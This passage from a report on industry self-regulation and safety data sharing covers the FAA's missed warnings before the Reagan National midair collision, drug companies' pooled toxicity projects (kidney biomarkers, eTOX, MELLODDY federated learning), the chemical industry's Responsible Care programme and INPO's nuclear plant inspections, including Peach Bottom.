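| FAA air traffic managers | Radar records, reports from pilots and controllers, and automated risk alerts | They missed the pattern and didn't act on controllers' proposals |
| ASIAS | Airline recordings, crew reports and access to radar data | It didn't actively monitor how close aircraft came |
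| PSA Airlines | Its own data and ASIAS comparisons | It couldn't see the radar measures |
| US Army | Few reports and no programme for monitoring helicopter flights | It didn't join ASIAS or request FAA data |

The FAA had an automated system designed to pick out dangerous encounters from radar data. It flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff reviewed them mainly to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported close calls in the same period. A helicopter could pass very close to an airliner without breaking a rule if its pilot had agreed to keep the airliner in sight.

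Airline pilots filed 16,116 reports about the airport between February 2020 and October 2024. Only 85 of them, about one in 190, described close calls with helicopters, so these were easy to overlook even though pilots filed more than one a month on average.

Comparing Reagan National Airport with others could have been falsely reassuring, because the data on collision-avoidance instructions didn't cover the height at which the two aircraft collided. Collision-avoidance systems issued instructions to climb or descend 13.9 times in every 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. The systems don't give these instructions to an aircraft descending below 900 feet, because they would produce too many false alarms near runways. They do give a simpler warning of nearby traffic at lower heights, but about half the commercial aircraft using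 the airport weren't set up to record it.

The Army could have discovered another part of the problem by monitoring its own flights. Radar records for 13 months show 523 helicopter flights on the stretch of Route 4 that included the crash site, and 260 of them exceeded the height limit at least once. Defence Department policy already required a monitoring programme, but an Army official testified that the department had declined to fund it.

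More data might not have helped, because some people at the airport already knew about the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group that included tower controllers proposed moving Route 4 or closing the section beside the airport. The FAA did neither, and group members recalled getting little explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused because it used that word for dangers on the ground. The FAA was also supposed to review the chart every year, but couldn't produce records of any review.

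The NTSB's findings reflect this order of importance. The agency listed the FAA's choice of route first in the probable cause, along with the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations. It also blamed the air traffic system's reliance on pilots seeing each other, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the tower staff's workload and errors, and the Army's failure to warn its pilots that their altimeters could be wrong. It listed the lack of effective data sharing only as a contributing factor.

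ASIAS was therefore only part of the failure, but its design made no one responsible for the gap. MITRE could analyse the data and a board could approve studies, yet only the FAA could move the route. ASIAS also didn't examine individual events, so a single alarming encounter would not have prompted an inquiry.

### What investigators recommended and what changed

The FAA had no agreed definition of when two aircraft were too close, which made it hard to compare airports or track trends. Even the first and later counts of close encounters near Reagan National Airport conflicted, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation by the investigator who led the work on safety data. The NTSB recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition and publish a database of encounters and their locations.

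The FAA could build that database from radar without publishing any pilot's confidential report. The database is probably the most useful of the recommendations on data, because independent researchers, local officials and rival operators could then look for dangers without asking the ASIAS board for permission.

The NTSB also wants:

- the Army to monitor its helicopter flights and find out why its pilots don't file reports;
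- the Transportation Department's inspector general to check whether air traffic facilities share safety data with everyone affected;
- an independent panel to examine the safety culture of the FAA's air traffic organisation, where some current and former staff feared retaliation for raising concerns.

Better equipment would give pilots a last defence against collisions. The NTSB recommended that aircraft in busy airspace carry a receiver and display showing the positions that other aircraft broadcast. In a simulation of the crash, such a system warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The equipment they had warned them about 20 seconds before and didn't give the helicopter's position. The NTSB had recommended the technology for years, but in November 2024, two months before the crash, the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate. An FAA official supported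 the change at the NTSB's hearing after the crash.

In March 2025 the FAA removed the section of Route 4 beside Reagan National Airport from its charts and restricted the use of two runways during certain helicopter flights. It has since used radar data to look for similar conflicts at other airports, and in December 2025 it announced a single safety management system for the whole agency. By the time of the NTSB's final report in January 2026, the FAA said it had also studied the airspace around Reagan in depth, but it hadn't given the board the analysis.

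The NTSB also asked the FAA to tell operators promptly when their aircraft are involved in a close encounter. Many helicopter operators near Washington did not know how often their helicopters had triggered airliners' collision-avoidance systems. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

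## Drug companies sharing toxicity data and safety tests

Drug companies risk more by sharing toxicity data than car makers and airlines did by pooling records of products already in use, which revealed little about their plans. A toxicity result is most useful alongside the chemical structure of the compound that caused it, but a rival can use the structure to work out what the company is developing. Many of these compounds have no patent yet, so a company could lose the chance to patent one if its structure leaked.

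Three projects avoided this problem in different ways. Members of the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium worked on safety tests, which they could share without revealing the drugs they were developing. In eTOX, companies gave old animal studies to a trusted intermediary that controlled who could see them. In MELLODDY, ten companies trained a shared prediction model while each kept its data private.

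### Why drug companies wanted a better kidney test

Kidney damage accounts for about 8% of drug failures before human trials and 9% during them, according to *Drug-induced kidney injury* (Connor, Roberts and Tong, 2024). Doctors and toxicologists usually look for it with blood tests for creatinine and urea nitrogen, waste products that healthy kidneys remove. But kidneys have spare capacity, so the waste may not build up until the damage is extensive. By the time creatinine has doubled, the kidneys have lost about half their ability to filter blood.

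In animal studies, a pathologist can examine the kidneys for damage under a microscope, but this is rarely practical in a human trial. If a drug harms rats' kidneys at high doses, the company can't reliably detect the same damage early in volunteers, so it may abandon a drug that people could have taken safely. A urine test that detected damage early would help every company, whatever drugs it sold.

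### Testing the markers in rats

The consortium, run by the non-profit Critical Path Institute, considered 22 possible markers of kidney damage and put forward seven, all measured in urine. One was KIM-1, a protein that injured kidney cells produce and shed. Merck and Novartis identified and tested the markers, then shared their findings with the other members for further study, according to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results*.

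Merck, Novartis and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran 43 rat studies between them. They gave rats either a substance known to harm the kidneys, such as the cancer drug cisplatin, or one that doesn't harm them, usually for one to three weeks. They then measured the markers in the rats' urine and the two standard substances in their blood, and a pathologist graded the damage in a slice of kidney on a scale from 0 to 5.

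The researchers treated the pathologist's grade as the truth and checked how well each marker matched it. Any marker needs a cut-off, and lowering it catches more injured rats but also causes more false alarms. To compare markers across all possible cut-offs, they used the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen injured rat has a higher reading than a randomly chosen uninjured one. A perfect marker scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5.

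The scores below come from Novartis's studies of 739 rats, as reported in the European Medicines Agency's *Final Conclusions on the Pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS Experience* (2009). The kidney's filters separate fluid from the blood, and its tubules then recover useful substances from that fluid.

| Marker | Damage to tubules | Damage to filters |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine (standard) | 0.72 | 0.55 |
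| Urea nitrogen (standard) | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| KIM-1 | 0.89 | – |
| Clusterin | 0.85 | – |
| Total protein | – | 0.86 |
| β2-microglobulin | – | 0.89 |
| Cystatin C | – | 0.90 |

Creatinine was barely better than chance at detecting damage to the kidney's filters. The results for KIM-1 agreed well between laboratories, even though Novartis used a different strain of rat. To limit false alarms to 5% of uninjured rats, each laboratory needed a KIM-1 cut-off between 1.77 and 1.88 times the normal level.

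The evidence for the other six markers was thinner because only one company had measured each of them. Novartis measured four and Merck measured two. *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009), the FDA's review of the evidence, describes a worrying weakness even in KIM-1. When FDA scientists gave rats mercury, KIM-1 rose more than creatinine at lower doses but less at the highest dose, which caused the worst grade of damage. The dying cells may have stopped producing KIM-1.

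### What the regulators accepted

The consortium submitted its data to the FDA and the European Medicines Agency in June 2007. The reviewers asked for each rat's results and for proof that the laboratory methods were reliable. They also wanted pathologists to reread some tissue slides without knowing which rats had received a toxin. The consortium made eight more submissions by the end of November.

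The companies and the reviewers disagreed about rats that had received a toxin but showed no visible damage. The companies preferred to leave them out, arguing that a high reading in such a rat might reflect damage that was not yet visible or that the pathologist had missed by examining only one slice of one kidney. Either could be true, but the companies had too little data to show it, and leaving out these rats could make an oversensitive marker look accurate. The reviewers included the rats and counted their high readings as false alarms.

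In April 2008 the FDA sent the consortium its conclusions in a letter, *Review Submission of the Qualification of Seven Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity*. Both regulators accepted all seven markers for detecting sudden kidney damage in animal studies, though the FDA limited this to rats. Companies could choose to use the markers, but only alongside the standard blood tests and tissue examination. The consortium had also proposed using five of the markers in some early human trials. The regulators would consider that only case by case, and they refused to accept the markers for general monitoring of patients.

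Regulators call this kind of acceptance qualification. It applies to a stated use, which they can widen as evidence accumulates.

Qualification held the consortium's tests to a standard that its members hadn't set. If the consortium had approved its own tests, the companies could have settled for whatever evidence the least demanding member thought sufficient. Instead, they had to satisfy reviewers who could reject the tests and who published their criticisms. The FDA was not fully independent, because its own scientists had supplied some of the KIM-1 data, but the European agency examined the same evidence.

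The FDA did not require especially strong evidence. It accepted the markers despite nine weaknesses in the evidence that Blank and colleagues listed. This was reasonable because companies still had to do the old tests, so a poor marker might cause a false alarm but couldn't remove any existing protection.

A similar set of markers took another ten years to reach human trials. In 2018 the FDA accepted a panel of six, including KIM-1, for detecting kidney damage in healthy volunteers, according to *The Current State of the Art in Acute Kidney Injury*.

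Evidence on how widely companies use such tests is mixed. *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)*, a 2015 profile of another research consortium, describes the kidney markers the consortium helped qualify in 2010 as routine throughout the industry, though it is a favourable account of the consortium's own work. In 2024 Connor and colleagues, two of whom worked for the FDA, still described creatinine and urea nitrogen as the standard markers. Both accounts can be right if companies have added the new tests in animal studies without replacing the old ones.

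### Pooling old animal studies

Before companies test a drug on people, they give it to animals for weeks or months. They rarely publish these studies, and in 2010 most of the reports were on paper or in scanned files. The eTOX project began that year, with the aim of turning them into a searchable database. The Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry, sponsored it. *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* (Briggs, Barber and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project brought together 13 drug companies, 11 academic institutions and six smaller firms, with total funding of €18.7 million over seven years.

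The trusted intermediary was Lhasa Limited, a British charity with long experience of handling confidential toxicity data. Each company sorted its own compounds into four classes, which Cases, Briggs and colleagues (2014), in *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*, describe:

| Class | Who could see the structure | Who could see the toxicity results |
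|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, on request | Anyone, on request |
| Non-confidential | All project members | All project members |
| Confidential | The owner and Lhasa | All project members |
| Private | The owner | The owner |

Researchers building prediction models could also see a confidential structure if they signed a secrecy agreement. Companies didn't share private data but could use it to check how well the project's models worked on their own compounds.

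Hiding a compound's structure made its studies much less useful. Toxicologists mainly used the database for read-across, which means predicting a new compound's effects from those of similar compounds, and they can't tell which compounds are similar without knowing their structures. In August 2014, 37% of the 1,403 substances in the database were confidential. When the grant ended in December 2016, the database held 8,196 studies of 1,947 compounds, and the companies had disclosed the structures of 75% of the compounds (Sanz, Pognan and colleagues, *Legacy data sharing to improve drug safety assessment*).

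People outside the project could search only a small public subset. For anything more, they needed permission from the company that owned the data.

Progress was slow at first because most companies needed approval from their research heads and patent departments for each structure or report. At the end of 2012, three years into the project, only half had contributed anything, and the database covered just 160 substances. Companies also described the same injury in different words, so staff eventually had to match 105,000 terms to 7,300 standard ones.

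*Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology*, an early account of the project, explains that the companies disagreed about which data were most sensitive, with some worrying most about drugs they were already selling and others about drugs in development. Even data on an abandoned compound can be sensitive, because the company may later want to try the compound against another disease or may still be working on a closely related one.

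Companies have been similarly cautious with patient data. Yale and Duke universities act as intermediaries for two drug companies, but *Perspective on Data‐Sharing Requirements for the Necessary Evolution of Drug Development* reported in 2020 that such sharing still covered only low-risk data on approved drugs.

If companies mostly release old compounds, predictions for new kinds of drug may be less accurate. Sanz and colleagues compared the chemistry of the eTOX compounds with that of the companies' own collections and found that the database represented those collections well, which eases this concern somewhat.

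### What the pooled studies could predict

Of the 1,854 compounds in the database with four-week rat studies, 965, or 52%, had some effect on the liver. No company could have worked out this industry-wide rate from its own files. Suppose 20 of these compounds share a particular chemical group, and 18 of them affected the liver. At the 52% rate, chance alone would produce 18 or more out of 20 less than once in 2,000 tries, so a chemist would have good reason to try removing the group.

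Sanz and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say that a pattern like this makes it highly probable that the chemical group causes the harm. Compounds that share one group often share others, and someone who checks thousands of groups will find a few striking patterns by chance.

By the end of the project, its members had built nearly 200 prediction models from the database and public sources. Only 12 predicted organ damage in living animals, although most of the pooled studies had examined such damage. Another 97 covered a drug's unwanted effects on vital functions such as the heartbeat. Most of the rest predicted the results of laboratory tests or how the body absorbs and transports a drug.

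The companies had not designed their studies for building models, which need a comparable figure for every compound. One liver injury might have occurred in a rat on a very high dose and another in a dog on a low one. In 2014 eTOX offered 74 models, but none yet used the companies' animal studies. Sanz and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the final set, so the number of models is weak evidence of how useful they were.

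There is better evidence that the database itself was useful. Toxicologists used it to assess impurities left over from manufacturing, which companies often haven't tested separately. An analysis of the pooled studies supported an existing guideline that patients can safely take up to 1 milligram a day of an impurity for life if it doesn't damage DNA. The analysis also suggested that higher limits would be safe in short early trials.

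Companies could also use the database to learn about their rivals. One company found that others had already pursued the same biological target in more than 15% of the stored compounds. This information can help companies determine whether a side effect comes from the target, which would affect every drug aimed at it, or from one particular compound. It also shows which targets competitors once considered worth pursuing, so even old safety data can be commercially useful.

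### What the successor changed

A second project, eTRANSAFE, ran from 2017 to 2023, also with 13 drug companies. In eTOX, companies had shared only group results, such as the average for all the rats on one dose. Sanz, Pognan and colleagues report in *eTRANSAFE* that companies in the second project shared results for individual animals from almost 10,000 studies. The companies extracted the new data electronically, which avoided copying errors. The project also added information on side effects in people, so users could check how well animal studies had predicted them.

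One such comparison covered skin damage from four cancer drugs. Rats developed some of the severe skin problems that patients had, while monkeys were less sensitive. Four drugs are too few to settle whether rats predict skin damage in patients better than monkeys do, although an earlier analysis of more drugs had also suggested this.

Records of individual animals could also serve as controls in new studies. Every toxicity study needs a control group that doesn't receive the drug, and these untreated animals are much the same from study to study. The team built a prototype that selects suitable animals from old studies to form a "virtual control group", which could eventually replace some of the live animals in new studies.

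The eTRANSAFE software could also export a finished model without any information about the compounds used to train it, so companies could share models built on data they would never release.

### Training one model without moving the data

MELLODDY applied this idea on a much larger scale. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how ten drug companies trained a model on roughly 20 million compounds and more than 40,000 types of laboratory test. The tests measured things such as a compound's effect on a particular protein. They are much quicker than animal studies but provide less information about harm to a whole body.

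The simplest way to build such a model would be to pool everyone's data. *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology* calls that infeasible for private research data because of confidentiality. Companies in eTOX had pooled their data, but for fewer than 2,000 compounds.

MELLODDY used federated learning, in which the model's adjustments travel between companies and the data stay where they are:

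1. Each company converted its compounds into a common format, a list of chemical features, and removed the original structures and the names of its tests. It put the result in its own secure cloud account.
2. Every company received a model with two parts. The "trunk" converts a compound's features into a summary that is useful for many predictions, and the "head" uses that summary to predict the results of one company's own tests.
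3. Each company ran a small batch of its data through the model and calculated which adjustments would reduce the errors.
4. It applied the adjustments to the head privately and sent those for the trunk to a central server in disguised form.
5. The server added up the ten sets of trunk adjustments and returned the total. Each company removed the remaining disguise and updated its trunk, so all ten trunks stayed the same.
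6. The companies repeated these steps, typically for about 20 passes through the data, until the model stopped improving.

Together they were minimising

*total error = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w₁₀E₁₀*

where each *E* is one company's prediction error and each *w* is the weight it receives. Companies with more data had more influence, and this worked better than weighting them more equally.

In a simplified example of the disguise with three companies, each pair agrees on a secret number, which one company adds and the other subtracts. All three also add 100, which the server doesn't know about.

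| Company | Real adjustment | Secret numbers | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +50, +20, +100 | 174 |
| B | 7 | −50, +30, +100 | 87 |
| C | 1 | −20, −30, +100 | 51 |
| Total | 12 | +300 | 312 |

The pairs of secret numbers cancel out when the server adds everything up. The companies then subtract the remaining 300 to get the correct total of 12. No company learns another's adjustment, and both the adjustments and the total stay hidden from the server.

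The companies would not even let anyone calculate how similar their compounds were to those of other members, according to *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*. An outside auditor examined the platform, and at least three companies had to review every later change to its code.

### What could still leak

The companies needed to disguise their adjustments as well as keep their data in-house. An attacker who saw one company's undisguised adjustments could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether that company had used a particular compound, which could reveal a secret drug programme.

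Adding up the companies' adjustments hides which company made each one. A member could still discover that another company had used a compound, but not which of the other nine. It might guess if only one rival worked on the relevant disease. The protection also failed if one company joined or left during training, because the others could compare the results before and after. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a contract that lets companies join or leave only in groups.

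The safeguards relied on members following the rules, even if they were curious about each other's data. Oldenhof and colleagues argue that sabotage would make little sense, because a company that fed in false data could harm its own predictions more than anyone else's. This argument is less convincing for a company that only holds back its best data. The disguise makes it hard to measure how much each member has contributed, so the others might never notice. In the sharing game described earlier, firms cooperate partly because they can shut out a rival that takes without giving, but here they would struggle to identify such a rival.

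### How much the shared model improved predictions

The companies compared the shared model with models that each had trained alone, testing them all on data that had not been used in training. Oldenhof and colleagues report that the shared model was typically 4% better at sorting compounds into active and inactive, and 2% better at estimating the strength of an effect. It could also make confident predictions for about 10% more kinds of compound.

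These percentages measure how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the shared model covered:

*gain = (shared score − solo score) ÷ (1 − solo score)*

*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, calls the improvements modest and reports that the companies' own models already scored between 0.6 and 0.8 at sorting compounds. The percentage gains are shares of the gap between a model's score and a perfect 1. A 4% gain would therefore raise a sorting score of 0.7 to 0.712, and a 2% gain would raise a score of 0.35 at estimating strength to 0.363.

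Even so, all ten companies saw an improvement, with larger gains for tests of toxicity and of how the body handles a drug. A small gain may be worthwhile to a company that evaluates thousands of compounds a year. Computing in the third year cost about $1.2 million, or $120,000 per company, excluding staff time, audits and legal work. Wider coverage may matter more than the gains in accuracy, because a company most needs help with compounds unlike any it has tested before.

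The comparison measured how well the models predicted laboratory results, not whether companies dropped dangerous compounds sooner or patients suffered fewer side effects.

### What lasted after the grants ended

When the eTOX grant ended, some of the project's smaller firms took over its software and sold access to it, and a board of users oversaw the work. The database also became part of eTRANSAFE, which had its own public funding, so the data survived partly because of a second grant.

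By the end of eTRANSAFE in 2023, many member companies were using its platform in their daily work, according to the project's leaders. Some cooperation has continued since. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*, published in November 2025, grew out of the project and proposes an easier way to build joint models from companies' private data.

The MELLODDY team published its code and in 2022 reported interest in using the platform after the project. Other groups have since taken up federated learning. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* reported in April 2026 that five drug companies were running a federated pilot called FAITE for biologic drugs such as antibodies. Their data come from tests done in many different ways, which federated learning doesn't fix, so the companies would still need the kind of tedious standardisation that eTOX did.

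Companies haven't become much more open with the data themselves. In October 2026, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* reported that companies were often unwilling to share their compounds, even failed ones.

A single company can also pay to maintain a shared platform. Eli Lilly lets other firms use some of its prediction models through a platform called TuneLab, and in return they let Lilly train the models on their data by federated learning. This gives Lilly a commercial reason to maintain the platform without a grant. But firms that use TuneLab depend on a competitor that could change the terms or shut it down, whereas the ten MELLODDY companies had to approve their platform jointly.

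## Chemical and nuclear self-regulation

American nuclear utilities and chemical companies promised rivals in their own industries that they would run their plants more safely. Drug companies pooled data and tests but made no such promise. After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the nuclear industry set up a body to inspect its plants. After gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984 and killed thousands of people, the chemical industry wrote a code of conduct and left each company to check its own compliance.

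### The chemical industry's code

King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little on its own to improve its reputation. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which had begun in Canada four years earlier. All of the association's roughly 180 members, which made most US chemicals, had to take part.

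Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures companies should have but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Responsible Care let every firm choose its own target, so it lacked even a common minimum like the 20 hours set by the least willing firm in the earlier example of a unanimous vote.

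Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox attribute the lack of penalties partly to antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can punish one another.

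### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report how much of each listed chemical they release. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of those firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

A pound of arsenic does much more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so the researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They took the weights from the amounts at which companies must report an accidental spill:

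*weighted emissions = sum of (pounds released ÷ reportable amount in pounds)*

The reportable amount is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol. A plant that released 3 pounds of arsenic and 10,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol would therefore score 3 + 2 = 5.

Large plants release more pollution than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. So for each year, King and Lenox estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry would release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate. They then averaged the scores of each firm's plants.

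Members' scores improved by 0.045 points a year less than those of non-members, a small difference given that firms' scores typically varied by about 0.8 points. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between firms, though that test depended on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox therefore put more weight on the finding that members did not improve faster, and less on the finding that they improved more slowly.

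A comparison of total weighted emissions was more robust. After Responsible Care began, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. The gap remained significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, although they had only three years of data from before the programme. They suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to non-members.

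Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so an association that reported only its members' progress could have presented the programme as a success. In 2002 the association responded to the research by citing changes it had made since, including a new management system and a security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

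### Adverse selection

The standard example of adverse selection is the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars keep them and the cars left for sale are worse than average.

A safety badge can attract firms with poor records and put off clean ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that membership costs $1 million a year in fees and paperwork. A firm with a poor record joins because the badge saves it $3 million in lawsuits and protests, while a clean firm stays out because it would gain only $500,000. Now suppose an inspector makes every member meet a strict standard, which would cost the poor performer another $5 million and the clean firm nothing. The poor performer leaves, and customers can then trust the badge, which makes it worth more to clean firms.

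King and Lenox found that firms were more likely to be members if they polluted more than similar firms or worked in a dirtier part of the industry. Large firms, well-known firms and those that mainly made chemicals were also more likely to belong, probably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

This is only partial evidence of adverse selection, because most early members already belonged to the trade association and didn't join to get the badge. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 also polluted more than comparable non-members, but so did the firms that left. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing in or clean ones leaving.

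Moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when protected from the consequences, may better explain members' slow progress. After an accident, a company could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice, even if it had changed nothing.

### Later studies and outside certification

Responsible Care is hard to judge mainly because its members might have polluted differently even without it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, dealt with this partly by looking at each company's other plants. Local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey, for example, might persuade the whole company to join, but it shouldn't directly affect how much its plant in Louisiana pollutes. If pollution in Louisiana changes anyway, the programme is a likely cause.

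Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so this equaled nearly four years of lost progress. The exact figure is uncertain, because an earlier version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, found increases of 7% to 9% in some tests of pollution relative to plant size and no clear effect in others. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

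Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that the same two economists found fewer accidents among members between 1988 and 2001. Li and colleagues found no such benefit between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because other companies had caught up. Companies had more reason to follow the advice on accidents, even when nobody checked, because an explosion destroys their own equipment and injures their own staff, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people.

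From 1996 the association tried to improve the checks by having people from other companies review members' management processes, but these reviewers didn't audit compliance with regulations. Campaigners tested the programme's promise of openness in 1992 by telephoning 192 facilities with nine questions, and only about one in ten answered them all. When they repeated the exercise in 1998, after the reviews had begun, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the information the programme required.

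In 2002 the association decided to require certification by independent auditors. Members had to begin obtaining it in 2005 and renew it every three years. Two later studies compared how members and non-members changed after the requirement took effect:

- Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.
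- Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions, although an early draft of this research had reported a reduction.

Certification could have had a small benefit that was too hard to detect, but these results give little support to Andrew King's later statement, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". One likely explanation for the results is that the auditors certified a company's management system, and an honest auditor can confirm that a company sets targets and reviews them every year even if the targets are easy.

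### How nuclear plants inspect each other

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter government rules. In December 1979 the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described its inspections in *Changing Business as Usual*. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone.

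The team spent two weeks analysing data that the plant had sent in advance, then two weeks on site. It watched operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, saw the plant start up or shut down. It also looked at how well the plant trained its staff and corrected its mistakes. The team didn't use a checklist, because INPO didn't want plants to focus on ticking boxes. It then spent another week or two writing the report and reviewing it with INPO's president.

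The plant then had to say how it would fix each problem, and INPO followed up more closely if the plant was doing badly. Lessons that might help other plants went onto a private website without the plant's name. The visiting engineers also took back ideas that could improve their own plants.

INPO could attract qualified inspectors because it matched the industry's salaries, which government agencies often can't do. The utilities funded its budget, which was $99 million in 2010.

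### Grades, chief executives and insurance

Each site receives a grade from 1 (best) to 5. When the oil spill commission reported, about 40% of sites had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4.

Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner afterwards, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1. Executives could also offer to lend staff to a struggling utility.

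The grades affected what utilities paid for insurance. The utilities insured their plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they jointly owned. The insurer's staff could read the grades at INPO's office, and the insurer charged less to cover well-run plants. Because the utilities shared the insurer's losses, each had a financial reason to care how the others ran their reactors.

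A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and none had tried. INPO could also suspend a member after appealing to the member's chief executive and board. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that INPO had never needed to do so, but that suspension would make insurance harder to get. An expelled chemical company, by contrast, could keep making chemicals.

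### Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest early test was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which Philadelphia Electric ran. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to the utility's board. Austin (1988), the utility's president, forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the utility's two top executives |
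| December 1985 | INPO finds "unacceptably low" standards and gives the plant a 5 |
| October 1986 | INPO sees some improvement and raises the grade to 4 |
| March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut after reports that operators were sleeping on duty |
| September 1987 | INPO inspects again and gives the plant another 5 |
| January 1988 | Pate writes to the board |

Pate met the utility's executives privately and wrote repeatedly to warn them, but he found them defensive. The NRC also fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for a series of operator errors, which it linked to complacency among the staff. The company responded with two improvement programmes and a new group of managers, but the operators' behaviour didn't change.

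The reports of sleeping operators came from six General Electric engineers the utility had hired to make the control room more professional. They told the utility's managers first, and went to the NRC when nothing improved. The utility's own investigators then heard allegations that nearly every control-room operator had slept or been inattentive at some point. Staff also described video games and rubber-band fights.

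INPO's inspectors had noticed poor discipline and weak supervision, but Pate's chronology doesn't mention them seeing anyone asleep. Operators know when 20 visitors are in the building, so an inspection they expect may miss what happens on an ordinary night shift. People who work there every day can see it, but they need somewhere to report it.

Even after the shutdown, the utility blamed the operators and insisted its head office was sound. When INPO listed the remaining problems in October 1987, the chief executive asked, in effect, whether INPO realised the company had just reorganised. In December the company at first refused to let INPO read its investigation files.

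Pate then bypassed the executives and wrote to the board. He called the operators' conduct an embarrassment "to the industry and to the nation" and held senior management responsible. He also asked the company to send his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. In a covering letter, Austin wrote that Pate had raised no new substantive issues, but accepted that management's response had been inadequate. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, five days after sending the letter, according to TMIA (2019), a campaign group.

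The oil spill commission treats the removal of the utility's leaders as the moment when INPO earned its authority. But the removal came more than three years after the first warning, and the plant kept running for 15 months after its first grade of 5. The commission says that such a grade triggers a shutdown, but if that was already the rule in 1986, INPO didn't enforce it. The leaders left only after the NRC had closed the plant, a much heavier penalty for the company than embarrassment at a meeting with other executives.

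The NRC also continued to apply pressure afterwards. In September 1988 it confirmed that its fine over Peach Bottom was the largest it had ever imposed on a utility (NRC, 1988). Its chairman, Lando Zech, wrote that the plant would stay shut until the agency was satisfied that the public was safe.

### Why the nuclear industry could enforce its rules

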